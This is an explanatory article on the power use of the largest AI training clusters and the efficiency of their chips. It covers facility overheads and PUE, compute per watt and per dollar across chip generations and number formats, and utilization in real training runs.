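# Power use of the largest AI training clusters and the efficiency of their chips

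## Compute, power and efficiency in a training cluster

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialized chips at one site, connected by a network fast enough for them to train a single AI model together. The chips, called accelerators, are designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI depends on. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Accelerators do far more arithmetic per watt and per dollar than they did in 2012, but the largest clusters have still grown in power, chip count and floor space. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each year from 2019 to early 2025, the leading clusters' computation per watt rose by about a third and their power needs doubled. The largest known site now has about 1.2 gigawatts of power capacity for its computing equipment,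 according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

The growth in power and computation over this period can be measured, but it is harder to establish whether better efficiency caused it, because that depends on what developers would have built with less efficient chips.

### Sites, clusters and training runs

To train a model, a developer feeds it data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts its internal numbers and repeats. In a cluster, each chip handles a share of the data or of the model and exchanges results with the others. The chips work in step, so one slow chip delays the rest. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes, from the grid connection down to the chip, a Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs and about 150 megawatts of power.

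A site and a cluster are different units. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Pilz and colleagues defined a cluster more narrowly, as a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training. A training run, the training of one model, may occupy only part of a cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can split a facility among many users and jobs. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three developers with available estimates. The size of a site therefore shows what a developer could use for one run there, which may be much more than any run has used.

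Developers want larger clusters because models have improved predictably with training compute, the total arithmetic done in training. Improvement is usually measured by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and *scaling laws* describe how the loss falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C can stand for compute, L∞ is a floor, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent α is small in many language-model experiments. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor, so developers must keep multiplying compute to make steady progress. They can also use the curve to forecast a large run's loss from small, cheap runs before paying for it, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. Such forecasts can fail, and *Small-Scale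 Experiments* (2026) found that those from very small models need rigorous tuning and careful extrapolation.

### Compute, number formats and H100-equivalents

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The compute used in a training run is a total in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Ostrovsky puts the training compute of recent frontier language models at around 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and a training run of that size would take about six days at that speed. A real run takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

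Peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to store each number. A shorter format takes less memory and less work to process but loses detail, like writing "$15 billion" for a sum known to the cent. Pilz and colleagues describe a move from 32-bit formats to 16-bit ones in the late 2010s and then toward 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now assumes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. These changes complicate comparisons over time, and an efficiency figure means little unless its format is given. If a chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, a developer who changes format doubles the operations per second without buying any hardware.

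Clusters also mix chips of different makes and generations, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. Epoch AI divides the site's 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes *sparsity*, a shortcut that skips zeros and that most training runs do not use. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). For chips without 8-bit support, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. A rise in H100-equivalents across chip generations can therefore reflect shorter number formats as well as better hardware. The measure also leaves out memory and networking.

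Efficiency here means compute per watt or compute per dollar. Compute per watt is FLOP/s divided by the power, in watts, that either the chip alone or the whole facility draws. Compute per dollar is FLOP/s divided by the inflation-adjusted price of the hardware.

### Power from the grid to the chip

A watt (W) is a rate of energy use of one joule per second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Data sheets list a chip's rated power as its thermal design power (TDP), the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so TDP also approximates the chip's maximum power draw. The H100, for example, is rated at 700 W, and Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured a mean peak of 696 W under a stress test and 72.5 W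 when the chip was idle.

Power passes through several layers of equipment between the grid and the chip. At Meta's site, utility power goes through voltage conversion to main switchboards of around 3 MW each. For planning, Meta assigned 2.7 MW of each switchboard's capacity to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical systems. Smaller switchboards then feed power panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), which feed the server racks. Each device has its own limit, so one panel can be full while the hall as a whole has power to spare. In a training job that spans the hall, the fullest panel limits how far every chip can speed up.

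A standard server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, of which the GPUs account for 5.6 kW. The rest goes to CPUs, memory, network links and fans. The switches that connect servers also draw power. The total drawn by all this equipment is the *IT power*. *Facility power* also includes cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overhead.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs take about 40% of the power of an AI data center at peak operation. The estimate multiplies three overheads, based largely on Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems. Servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, all IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. The facility therefore draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, so a chip rated at 1,200 W requires about 2.9 kW of facility power.

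| Component | Share of facility power (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Rest of the server: processors, links between chips, storage | 22% |
| Other IT equipment: switches between servers, management computers | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 29% |

The facility overhead is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's default for Google, Amazon and other operators of very large data centers is 1.2 instead of 1.4, which would raise the GPUs' share to about 48%. The IT overheads look about right for Meta's site. Its 150 MW, which appears to be IT power, comes to 1.8 kW per GPU. Meta planned to run each GPU at about 960 W, or 53% of that, which is close to the 57% implied by Epoch AI's IT multipliers.

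Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. At 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, fans, pumps and losses. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52 across data centers of all kinds, but new ones routinely reach 1.3 or lower. These figures are annual averages. Epoch AI's 1.4 is a *peak PUE*, the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

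PUE also misses some of the electricity used for cooling, because fans inside a server count as IT power (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*). It does not measure how efficiently the chips compute either.

Most published power figures for clusters are calculated this way rather than metered. Pilz and colleagues multiplied rated chip power by the number of chips, by an overhead for other hardware, and by PUE. They set the hardware overhead at 2.03, whereas Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the same kind of data, uses 1.82. That difference alone changes a cluster's estimated power by about a tenth.

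### Capacity and draw

A site's power capacity is the most it can draw by design, and its actual draw at a given moment is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 MW of IT capacity and a peak PUE of 1.4 would have a facility capacity of 140 MW and draw perhaps 84 to 112 MW on average. A news story could give any of these figures as the size of the site.

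*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the computing load a facility can serve from the grid capacity its owner requests from the utility, which includes cooling and a safety margin. It estimates that US data centers use only around 50% of their grid connections on average.

Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data and found that eight-GPU H100 servers averaged no more than 76% of their 10.2 kW rating, even during heavy training. But operators cannot plan for the average alone, because chips training the same model reach peak power at the same time. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centers in which these joint peaks left training servers with only about 3% headroom. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026)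 quotes the head of a power-equipment company as saying that half the load of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds.

Capacity is the better measure of how large a cluster its owner chose to build, while draw better reflects electricity use. Outsiders can also estimate capacity far more easily, using permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. These estimates still have considerable error. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

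### Two identities and a choice

Two equations connect these quantities:

**Compute = power × compute per watt**

**Power = number of chips × facility power per chip**

Compute here means the cluster's speed in FLOP/s. Both equations hold by definition, provided their terms cover the same equipment. If power means the whole facility's power, compute per watt must also be measured for the whole facility. Under Epoch AI's multipliers, the facility's compute per watt is 41% of the figure for the chip alone. Better cooling can raise the facility's compute per watt without any change to the chip.

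The operator also has some influence over these terms. Meta's engineers divided a fixed IT power budget by the IT power per GPU to find how many GPUs would fit. Lowering the power limit reduces each GPU's speed by a smaller percentage than its power, and leaves room for more GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the cluster would do the most work with each GPU at 80% of its 1,200 W maximum.

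A hypothetical cluster has 1,000 chips, each of which runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 2 kW of facility power. The cluster therefore runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and needs 2 MW. A new chip is twice as fast in the same number format and also needs 2 kW. Ardestani and colleagues report a gain of this size in performance per watt from the H100 to the GB200. The owner can replace the old cluster in several ways.

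| Cluster | Chips | Facility power | Compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 1,000 | 2 MW | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| New chips, same compute | 500 | 1 MW | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| New chips, some of each | 750 | 1.5 MW | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| New chips, same power | 1,000 | 2 MW | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| New chips, more power | 4,000 | 8 MW | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The efficiency gain is the same in all four new clusters. It makes it possible to halve the power, but the power doesn't have to fall. The same gain could also have come from a chip that runs at the old speed but needs only 1 kW. Matching the old compute would then take 1,000 chips instead of 500, at the same 1 MW.

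In the cluster of 4,000 new chips, compute rises eightfold because efficiency doubles and power quadruples. Since these factors multiply, logarithms can divide the growth between them consistently. The *log share* of efficiency is ln 2 / ln 8, or one third, and that of power is ln 4 / ln 8, or two thirds. These shares do not explain the growth. The owner may have wanted 8 MW regardless of what the chips could do, or may have found a cluster of that size worth building only because the chips had improved. In the second case, the growth would be a *rebound*, in which greater use cancels some or all of the expected saving.

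When chips become twice as efficient, a cluster's owner can halve the power for the same compute, double the compute for the same power, choose something in between, or more than double the compute by also using more power. Which of these did the owners of the largest clusters choose?

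## Compute per watt since 2012

The power these owners could have saved depends on how fast compute per watt rose. Published estimates range from 26% to 40% a year, which would multiply efficiency by 10 to 29 over ten years. The estimates cover different chips and years, but much of the disagreement comes from number formats, as a comparison of two chips shows.

### From the GTX 580 to the H100

In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern growth of deep learning, on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. Each card has 512 cores running at 1.544 GHz, and each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. The card's peak 32-bit speed is therefore 512 × 1.544 × 10⁹ × 2, or about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s (1.58 teraFLOP/s, or TFLOP/s), which matches the specification sheet *nVidia GeForce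 GTX 580* (2011). The card draws at most 244 W, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*.

Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Without sparsity, the 16-bit speed is half as high, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*.

| Chip and format | Peak TFLOP/s | Rated power | TFLOP/s per watt | Gain over GTX 580 |
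|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, 32-bit | 1.58 | 244 W | 0.0065 | 1 |
| H100, 32-bit | 67 | 700 W | 0.096 | 15 |
| H100, 16-bit matrix units | 989 | 700 W | 1.41 | 218 |

Nvidia released the GTX 580 in November 2010 and the H100 in 2022. Over those 12 years, a 15-fold gain in compute per watt works out to 25% a year, and a 218-fold gain to 57% a year. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 would raise the rates to 31% and 71%, but the GTX 580 was already two years old by then.

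The H100 is about 15 times as efficient as the GTX 580 in 32-bit arithmetic, and moving to 16-bit matrix units multiplies its efficiency by almost 15 again. Each step accounts for about half of the total gain on a log scale. Developers could benefit from the second step only because neural networks turned out to train well with less precise numbers. A weather model that needed full 32-bit arithmetic would have seen only the first 15-fold gain.

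### Why published rates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Format | Annual gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 26% | 23–29% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 16-bit matrix | 40% | none given |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 leading clusters, 2019–2025, whole facility | 16-bit | 34% | 25–43% |

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives the lowest rate. It divides each chip's 32-bit speed by its rated power and finds that the result doubled every 3.0 years, or grew 26% a year. The trend covers 43 of the dataset's 47 accelerators, which developers commonly used for machine learning; the other four lacked the necessary figures. The calculation leaves out matrix units and shorter number formats, so the rate is close to the 25% for the GTX 580 and H100 in 32-bit.

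Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) bases its rate on the 16-bit matrix speeds of the leading chips. Nvidia's flagships improved more slowly in that format. The V100 of 2017 delivered 125 TFLOP/s at 300 W, and the B200 of 2024 about 2,250 TFLOP/s at 1,000 W, so compute per watt rose 5.4 times in seven years, or 27% a year. The higher rate may reflect chips from other makers. The most efficient chip that Epoch AI names is Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt against 1.4 for Nvidia's H100, but MTIA chips are not the main chips in the largest training clusters.

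Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. As an example, it says the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, or 32% a year. For leading chips in a fixed format, growth of about 30% a year up to 2024 fits this evidence better than 40%.

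The estimate by Pilz and colleagues covers whole facilities, but it mostly reflects progress in chips rather than in cooling and servers. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems in the dataset. For the rest, the researchers calculated power from the chips' ratings, with the same allowance for other hardware in every year. The reported and calculated values agree closely where both exist, with a correlation of 0.97, but a correlation across clusters of very different sizes provides little evidence about a change of a few percent a year.

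The change in chips suggests a rate at the bottom of the interval. V100s dominated the dataset in 2019 and H100s by mid-2024. Replacing V100s with H100s raises compute per watt 3.4 times, and the assumed improvement in cooling brings that to 3.8 times, or 25% a year over six years. The fitted trend may be steeper because some of the early clusters used chips less efficient than the V100.

Conventional supercomputers provide a more independent check. The Top500 list ranks them by their measured speed on a 64-bit benchmark and records the power they draw while running it. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Benhari and colleagues in which the efficiency of the list's most efficient machine rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, or 31% a year. Shorter number formats did not contribute to this gain, but the move from ordinary processors to GPUs did.

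These rates are slower than the historical norm. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and colleagues reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years (55% a year) since the 1940s, a trend now called *Koomey's law*. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years (31% a year) after 2000. AI chips improve faster than that only when they also switch to shorter number formats or new kinds of circuit.

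### Where the gains came from

Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. This energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking a transistor lowers its capacitance. It used to allow a lower voltage too, but voltages have fallen little since the mid-2000s, which is one reason Koomey's law slowed.

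The GTX 580 has 3 billion transistors and uses a 40-nanometer process, according to TechPowerUp. The H100 has 80 billion and uses a process called 4N, which is several generations newer. Transistors per watt of rated power rose from 12 million to 114 million, a factor of 9.3. The 32-bit speed per transistor also rose by a factor of 1.6, and multiplying the two gives the 15-fold gain in 32-bit speed per watt.

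**Matrix units.** A processor spends energy on arithmetic, but also on fetching and decoding each instruction and fetching the numbers to work on. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

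A matrix instruction does dozens of multiply-and-add operations for one round of overhead. The arithmetic takes about 110 picojoules, and the overhead adds about 30, or roughly a quarter more. This cuts the energy per operation by more than a factor of ten without changing the transistors or the number format.

Chips use less energy per operation when numbers have fewer bits. Multiplying by hand takes about four times as many steps when each number has twice as many digits, and the work in a circuit grows in roughly the same way. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, almost 16 times the 0.2 picojoules needed for two 8-bit ones. The energy for additions and data transfers falls less, roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

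Moving data can use far more energy than arithmetic. Reading one 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Using half as many bits per number roughly halves the energy needed to read it and lets the chip keep twice as many numbers in nearby memory.

Chips with dedicated circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit as in 32-bit, and chips with such circuits for 8-bit were about 13 times as fast in 8-bit as in 32-bit (Epoch AI). These ratios combine the effects of the dedicated circuits and the shorter number formats, because Nvidia and other designers introduced the two together.

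Dally also broke down the larger, thousandfold increase in how fast Nvidia's chips run trained models, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100.

| Source of gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

This gain is in speed per chip. Rated power tripled over the same period, from 235 W to 700 W, so compute per watt rose about 340 times with sparsity and about 170 times without it. Training usually gets the smaller gain because it rarely uses sparsity, which reduces accuracy by forcing half of the values to zero, as Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin*.

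The split also depends partly on how gains are attributed. Dally credits the manufacturing process with only a 2.5-fold gain, but Nvidia needed many more transistors to build the matrix units. Without smaller transistors, those units would have taken space and power away from the rest of the chip.

**Cooling and power conversion.** Pilz and colleagues assumed that the PUE of AI data centers fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. They calculated each year's value by subtracting 0.29 from the US average for all data centers, because the PUE of AI facilities was that much lower in 2023. This decline improves efficiency by about 2% a year and accounts for only 6% of their facility-level efficiency trend between 2019 and 2025, measured on a log scale.

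Better cooling can't contribute much more at a facility with a PUE of 1.1, since reaching 1.0 would save only 9% of its power. A facility that went from Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 to 1.1 would do 27% more computation per watt, a one-time gain about equal to one year of progress in chips.

### From the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia followed the H100 with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and then with Rubin in 2026. The table gives peak speeds per watt of rated power, without sparsity.

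| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

The B200 is about 60% more efficient than the H100 in both formats they share. Ardestani and colleagues reported a larger gain, a doubling, between the H100 and the GB200, a version of Blackwell rated at 1,200 W. Comparing rated speeds in a single format does not reproduce that doubling.

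Rubin has a range because Nvidia offers two default power settings. Chu and colleagues report that the higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. The upper ends of the ranges are slightly too high because they combine the lower power with the full peak speed from Nvidia's specifications.

Rubin is 1.7 to 2.2 times as efficient as the B200 in 8-bit and 4-bit, but no more efficient, and possibly less, in 16-bit. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the matrix units, which Nvidia made twice as wide only for the two shorter formats. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, compute per watt rose 28–36% a year in 8-bit but only 5–12% in 16-bit.

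In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rated compute per watt has fallen from 0.096 TFLOP/s for the H100 to between 0.06 and 0.07 for Rubin, which Nvidia lists at 130 TFLOP/s. Rubin probably draws less than its rated power when its matrix units are idle, so real efficiency may not have fallen. But the 32-bit trend behind the 26% figure no longer reflects what Nvidia is trying to improve.

Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, raises the same problem of formats. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that the chip delivers up to twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, Ironwood (TPUv7), and nearly three times the compute per pod, a group of several thousand linked chips.

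The TPU 8t reaches 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 4-bit, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Tom's Hardware reports that 4-bit arithmetic, which is new to Google's training chips, doubles the speed of the matrix units. In 8-bit the chip should therefore reach about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, only 37% more than Ironwood's 4.6 × 10¹⁵. The figure of nearly three times per pod is correct only if it compares the TPU 8t in 4-bit with Ironwood in 8-bit. If the claim about performance per watt is based on the same comparison, efficiency at a fixed precision may have improved little or not at all.

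Google also says that its data centers deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years ago (Vahdat). That is a gain of 43% a year, faster than any of the estimates above. Google does not say which number formats it compared, and its chips changed format during those years. Ironwood was the first TPU with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and earlier TPUs trained in 16-bit arithmetic (The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*).

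Google and Amazon rarely publish the rated power of their chips, so outsiders cannot calculate TPU or Trainium figures comparable to those in the table. According to XPU.pub, Ironwood's power and peak 8-bit speed are about the same as Blackwell's, which would make their efficiency similar.

Nvidia's design for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 1.6 TFLOP/s per watt. This figure overstates the site's efficiency, because the design must rely on GPUs running well below their maximum most of the time. It allows only 2.5 kW per GPU, including the GPU's share of all other power use at the site, and one GPU can draw 2.3 kW alone. Even at a GPU's lower setting of 1.8 kW, Epoch AI's multipliers imply about 4.4 kW of facility power.

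### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit

The efficiency gains from shorter number formats apply to training only if developers train in those formats, which is harder than running a finished model in them. Each training step changes the model's numbers by small amounts, which a coarse format can round away. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so developers give each small block of numbers a shared scale that makes those values cover the range the block needs. They also keep the most sensitive parts of the calculation in 16-bit or 32-bit formats.

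Training in 8-bit is now common. In 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit, and Epoch AI assumes most frontier runs now use the format. Training in 4-bit is newer. XPU.pub described Nvidia as positioning 8-bit for training and 4-bit for running models, but in 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) mostly in 4-bit, with results close to those of an 8-bit version. Nvidia now lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin. The largest developers rarely disclose their formats, so it is unclear how many frontier runs use 4-bit.

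Going from 8-bit to 4-bit would double Rubin's peak compute per watt again. After that, Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats to shrink further. Shorter formats account for the largest share of the gains in Dally's breakdown, so compute per watt would grow more slowly once formats stop shrinking, unless designers find gains elsewhere.

### Peak and delivered efficiency

These chip figures all use peak speeds, which training never sustains. *Utilization* is the useful arithmetic done per second divided by the peak speed. Epoch AI gives a range of 20–70% for machine-learning training, and Pilz and colleagues assumed 40%. Meta reported 38–43% for training Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit precision on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024.

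Low utilization reduces power less than it reduces compute, because a chip waiting for data still draws power. At 40% utilization and 76% of rated power, the level Newkirk and colleagues measured, an H100 server delivers about half of its rated compute per watt.

If utilization stayed the same from one generation to the next, peak figures would overstate efficiency but not its growth. However, shorter number formats could raise peak throughput faster than developers can use it. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The model processed 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion of its parameters for each one. With the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an average of about 340 TFLOP/s per chip.

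That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak. Meta got about 400 TFLOP/s from each H100 in 16-bit. Doubling the peak did not double the delivered speed, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because DeepSeek's model needs more communication between chips and its chips had slower links.

Memory is one reason chips run below their peak speed. In Epoch AI's data, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, doubled only about every four years. The GTX 580 can read 192 gigabytes per second, so at peak speed it does about 33 operations for every 32-bit number it reads. The H100 does about 590 for every 16-bit number, and Rubin about 910 for every 8-bit number. If a training step does fewer operations than that per number read, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the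 time.

Large matrix multiplications reuse numbers often enough to be limited by compute, but simpler steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, are limited by memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth per watt rose only about 6 times from the GTX 580 to the H100, while peak compute per watt rose 218 times. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the gain for these simpler steps to about 12 times.

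The network imposes a similar limit. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other GPUs in its server, counting both directions, but only about 100 with GPUs in other servers. As a developer spreads one training run over more chips, more of the traffic takes the slower route. Meta's utilization fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. Failures also reduce the time spent on productive work, which Google aims to keep above 97% on the TPU 8t (Vahdat).

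MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified accuracy, which shows how much of a chip's rated gain appears in actual training. Dally reported that the first H100 results were up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 results from two and a half years earlier. In the meantime, better software alone had made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures come from the same task, the new chip accounts for a speedup of about 2.7 times.

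An H100 has 1.75 times the rated power of an A100, so that factor works out to a gain of about 1.5 times per watt. The rated gain per watt is 1.8 times in 16-bit, or 3.6 times for a developer who moves from 16-bit on the A100 to 8-bit on the H100. With software improvements included, delivered speed per rated watt rose 3.8 times, more than either rated gain. Data sheets don't include these software improvements, which developers can get without buying a new chip.

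## Compute per dollar and the growth of budgets

A developer who wants more compute has to pay for chips as well as power. What a budget buys follows from an identity like the earlier two:

**Compute bought = budget × compute per dollar**

Most estimates of compute per dollar show gains of 30–50% a year. Spending on the largest clusters and training runs has grown by 90–250% a year, so most of the growth in compute has come from larger budgets.

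### Measuring compute per dollar

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices, but some chips have no public price because customers can only rent them. For those chips, Epoch AI's 2023 study started from the hourly cloud price and assumed a 40% profit margin. To make other chips comparable, it spread their purchase price over two years of use.

Rental prices also depend on the contract. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in its third-quarter 2026 filing that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Two developers using the same chips can therefore get different amounts of compute per dollar.

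Epoch AI's 2023 study, which covers the longest period, found that 32-bit compute per dollar doubled every 2.1 years across 33 machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023. That is growth of 39% a year, with a 90% interval of 27–54%. At that rate, a dollar bought about 38 times as much compute in 2023 as in 2012. A 2019 analysis by AI Impacts, which Epoch AI cites, found a similar doubling time of 2.3 years for ordinary processors.

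Training chips look like poor value when they are compared in 32-bit arithmetic. The best performer in the study was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which can do about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar over two years. An H100 at $30,000 can do only about a thirtieth as many per dollar. Developers buy the H100 anyway because it is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and because it has the memory and network links that a large cluster needs.

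### The average dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's latest figure is a gain of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, instead of comparing individual chips. The data cover 24 chips from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The table shows four of the twelve quarters, with averages calculated from Epoch AI's data.

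| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending | Total spending (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% | $3.8 billion |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% | $26.9 billion |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% | $42.9 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% | $60.1 billion |

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 because most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Purchases of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, also lowered the average. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in mid-2024 and gave a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Average performance per dollar then doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

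A growth rate based on so few chip generations depends heavily on how it is calculated. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year. The 49% figure comes from a trend line through all twelve quarters, and that line starts well below the actual value for early 2023.

Epoch AI tried to make its measure neutral between number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit gets the same score in both. But the score still depends on the format for the GB300, a later Blackwell chip that accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit but no faster in 8-bit. Scoring it in 8-bit, the format Epoch AI assumes for most frontier training, would lower the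 gain between the first and last quarters from 40% to about 31% a year.

Prices also differ in what they include. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its own, larger profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. An outside customer would pay more for TPUs, but Google still gets more computing power for its money when it builds clusters from them. A shift in spending toward such chips would raise average performance per dollar even if no chip improved.

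Chips have also become more expensive as they have improved. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure. Memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### What the largest clusters cost

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 2.1. Few owners publish what they paid, so the researchers usually multiplied the number of chips by a public price. They then multiplied by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network and 0.85 for a bulk discount, which brings the total to about 1.7 times the price of the chips alone. The estimates exclude the building and the electricity.

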